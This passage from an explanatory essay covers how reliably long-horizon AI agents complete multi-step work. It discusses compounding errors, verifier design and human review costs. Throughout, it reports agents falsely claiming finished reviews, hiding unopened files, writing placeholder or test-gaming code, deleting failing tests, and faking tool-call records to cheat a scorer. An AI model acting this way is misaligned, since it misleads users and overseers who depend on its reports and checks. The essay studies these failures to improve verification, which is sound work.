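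An experiment with a fixed task avoids some of this ambiguity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of one. All participants had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Keeping the task fixed matters because people with better AI tend to take on different work. METR had warned in May that the gains on old tasks, on new tasks and in value can then differ substantially.

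People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR describes its notes as unpolished, and the pilot covered only one task, so it can't show how much the speed-up would vary on others.

Fable 5 may have saved time by dividing the work better and needing less direction, or by carrying out each request more accurately, so that people spent less time on repairs. Because a person took part in every run, comparing the two models can't show how much the person added. Progress on this task is also unusually easy to measure by timing the script, so an agent can try one change after another without a careful plan.

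The speed-up probably has little to do with missing knowledge. Everyone got the same task, and switching models wouldn't supply any information that only the participants had. The same switch might save people less time in a company, where an agent may lose hours because nobody mentioned that the finance department had changed how it counts refunds.

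## Can agents check their own intermediate results?

Even a well-divided project fails if an agent builds on a part that is wrong, and checking for mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. As noted earlier, if an agent errs on 1% of steps, repairing nine in ten mistakes raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The same check raises its chance of completing ten steps only from 90% to 99%.

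The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, that the agent repairs every mistake the checker catches before starting the next step, and that neither checking nor repairing spoils correct work. With a second checker, it also matters whether the two miss the same mistakes. The table assumes that each checker catches 90% of mistakes.

| Steps | No check | One check | Second check misses the same mistakes | Second check is independent |
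| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 37% | 90% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that when a kind of checker never catches certain mistakes, adding more checks of that kind cannot raise the success rate above a fixed limit. It cites a 2025 test of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own mistakes when checking their work but caught the same mistakes when someone else presented them. If every later check also missed that 64.5%, the success rate over 100 steps could not exceed 52%.

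A checker can do as much harm by rejecting correct work as by missing mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a checker removes 90% of those mistakes but also spoils 1% of the correct steps. The error rate is then 0.1 × 1% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%, slightly worse than with no check, because there are 99 correct steps the checker could spoil for every mistake it could fix.

### Twenty requests in a row

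*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the best test of this arithmetic on real code. It turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, starts from the code it left after the previous request, and submits when it thinks it has finished. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never sees the results.

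On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the 20-request chains. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, agents would complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. They actually got every request right, without ever breaking an earlier test, in 39% of attempts. The 51% is higher because it also counts chains in which the agent had fixed its mistakes by the end.

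The failures weren't really independent, since all ten models failed 16% of chains on the first attempt and none failed another 16%. Requests that started from broken code also failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. This was partly because those requests were harder, but earlier failures also contributed, since the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' code. When the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, they did only about one point worse starting from it than from the developers' code, so the damage came mainly from unnoticed mistakes and not from badly written code.

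Telling agents only that verification had failed, then giving them one attempt at repair, raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. More detailed feedback helped more. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of feedback without details. The repairs also broke things that had worked. The share of chains with a test that passed at first and failed later rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Few users have a hidden test for every request, so these gains show the benefit of an outside check rather than what most people could achieve. Language models also wrote the requests, so some failures may come from unclear wording.

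### What each kind of verifier misses

| Verifier | What it can catch | What it can't catch, or often misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | code that breaks the rules of the language | code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Tests | wrong results in the cases someone wrote down | other cases, and requirements without a test |
| Machine-checked proof | any gap between the assumptions and the formal statement | a formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
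| Second model | suspicious code or reasoning, even without a test | mistakes it shares with the first model, and facts it has no access to |
| Person | work that meets the request but not its purpose | mistakes in long or tedious material |

In the sales project, a compiler would accept a reader that drops every refund. A test comparing the reader's total with the old system's revenue report would catch the error, but someone has to think of that test. An agent that has misunderstood refunds will probably repeat the mistake in its tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest reasoning errors for both people and models to detect, presumably because a missing step leaves no incorrect statement to notice.

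Machine-checked proofs come closest to removing the problem of compounding errors. If each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the whole proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct. But Lean checks every line, so nobody has to read them all.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. The statement takes only a few lines, but it relies on definitions, such as that of the zeta function, and an error in one could make the theorem different or even trivial. Lean can list the proof's assumptions, but people have to confirm that none were added. Similarly, an agent in the sales project could prove that the merged total equals the sum of the six readers' totals even if every reader dropped the refunds.

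### Reports of work that nobody did

A person who doesn't follow each step usually relies on the agent's report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing program or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted in the models' context windows. The agent left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line found only in that file.

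In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to be finished missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed 77%, but their users knew to look again. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to use subagents led them to open more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they hid the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thoroughness after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

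The problem also occurs in real sessions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from developers' conversations with agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The agents had often done some of the work they reported. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done".

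Giving up on a task early is a different fault from wrongly judging it finished. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found that when Kimi K2.6 stopped on its own, it had earned 0.11 of the available score on average, compared with 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. The older model mostly abandoned work it had barely begun, while the newer one more often misjudged how much remained.

Agents seem to falsely report success less often when someone else can check the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service tests with older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of their failed airline and retail tasks. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

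### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy the verifier without completing the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. They did so mostly in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check would expose them. Agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code to pass a faulty test, and some did so even when working alone.

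Reading the agent's record doesn't always help, because an agent may tamper with it too. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

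The usual defence is to put the check out of the agent's reach. Cuadron and Gupta ran their hidden tests on a separate system that received only the code the agent had saved. This stops an agent from deleting or rewriting a test, though incorrect code can still pass a weak test. Mutation testing can find weak tests by adding small bugs to the code and counting how many the tests detect.

### Review by the same model, another model or a person

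Cuadron and Gupta also had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code. Strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

A second study, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang and He), is much more encouraging. It tested agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before accepting the changes and missed the rest. Claude Opus 5's top five comments on each change identified 80% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed, or 72% overall, up from 48% for the best agent five months earlier. Together,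 the reviewers and Claude Opus 5 found 82%.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The second study counted the bugs that agents found but not their false alarms, and Opus 5 made about six comments per change. Suspecting everything doesn't help a reviewer that has to accept or reject the work. Also, the wrong code in the first study had already got past its author, so the most obvious mistakes were probably gone. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this difficulty: a stronger worker makes subtler mistakes, so the same checker catches a smaller share of them.

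*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the draft but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Pass rate | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% | $0.19 → $0.44 |
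| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% | $0.19 → $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% | $0.23 → $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% | $0.23 → $0.38 |

In the last row, the reviewer did more harm than good. In the first row, Opus 4.7 may mostly have been solving the problems again, since it did slightly better alone for about half the price. These were single-file problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a review in the middle of a long job would help.

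On long jobs, the value of a second checker depends largely on whether it misses the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 30% of mistakes, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they are identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Consistent with this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a different model family brought larger gains than self-checking. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing families reduced the correlation without eliminating shared errors. When both models make the same mistake, they agree, so the user gets no warning.

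Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 43% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 57%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from combining different models. Song also couldn't verify many of the same-model review records, so this is rather weak evidence.

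Giving the checker access to the outcome may help more than choosing a different model. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which an agent made repeated changes and simulated users measured their effect. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes made no difference or made things worse. A strong model then judged the changes by reading the work and the record of changes. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the work contained all the evidence of success, the same judge stopped accepting false progress.

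LongHorizon-Harness follows this approach, with an auditor that inspects the actual files and screen. Ma and colleagues report that the auditor used 19% to 38% of all tokens, depending on the benchmark.

Checking a report against the record is also easier than judging whether code is right. Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft, who studied the work reports, built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports this way. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The detector can still miss a mistake that left no trace in the record.

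### What human checking costs

Most obviously, reviewers need time to read the code. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read Carlini's 100,000-line compiler, which the agents wrote in two weeks. By comparison, the Opus 5 reviews cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes each.

Human reviewers also miss many bugs. In the study of past changes they missed half, and although that figure partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample, the bugs the researchers found in the projects' histories also split almost evenly between caught and missed. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people reviewing agents' code tend to approve it because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Such quick approval provides almost no check on the code.

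AI assistance doesn't automatically fix this. The study of past changes cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. It also cites a study of 4,335 code changes at a company, where automated reviews were associated with longer average times to close a change.

False reports add work. When a user challenged a false claim and the agent admitted it, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of work by the agent (median 5.6). These figures exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking.

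Waiting for a person to review work can take longer than the review itself. Suppose six subagents could finish the sales project in two and a half hours, but a person has to approve the work at each of the four handovers and takes two hours to respond each time. The project then takes ten and a half hours, even if each review takes only minutes. Checking only at the end would save most of the waiting, but by then a mistake in the merged database could have affected everything built on it. A compromise is to let automatic tests check the readers and have a person check the database before the calculations begin, because three later steps depend on it.

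### Gorman's "silent failing"

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that many stories of agents working alone for days describe failures that nobody noticed. Gorman uses the term "silent failing" for when an agent fails at a task, declares success and carries on, so that the errors spread into later work. Agents can hide the failure with tricks such as deleting failing tests or hardcoding the expected answers. Gorman says that Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser "didn't work" and that nobody has corroborated a case of reliable long-horizon autonomy. Gorman also sees growing reasons to believe that nobody will ever achieve it with this kind of technology.

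The evidence strongly supports the mechanism Gorman describes. Cuadron and Gupta measured almost exactly this process, and agents' reports often conceal it. But the verdict on the two projects is too harsh. Despite their serious faults, the compiler built a working Linux kernel and the browser displayed real pages.

Some successes have also been corroborated. The best AI versions of gotree passed all but one of the tests, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both tasks had exact checks that the agent couldn't alter, so these results show that long autonomous work can succeed with such checks, but not that an agent can be left alone on a project without them.

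The claim that nobody will ever achieve reliable autonomy is the weakest part of the argument. In Cuadron and Gupta's attempts without any outside check, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, got all 20 requests in a chain right, without ever breaking an earlier test, 28% of the time. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so 56% of the time. If every request had the same independent chance of failure, that chance would have fallen from about 6% to 3%. Completing 90% of chains would require lowering it to about 0.5%, which would take between two and three more halvings. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but since the failure rate halved in four months, there is little reason to think it has reached its floor.
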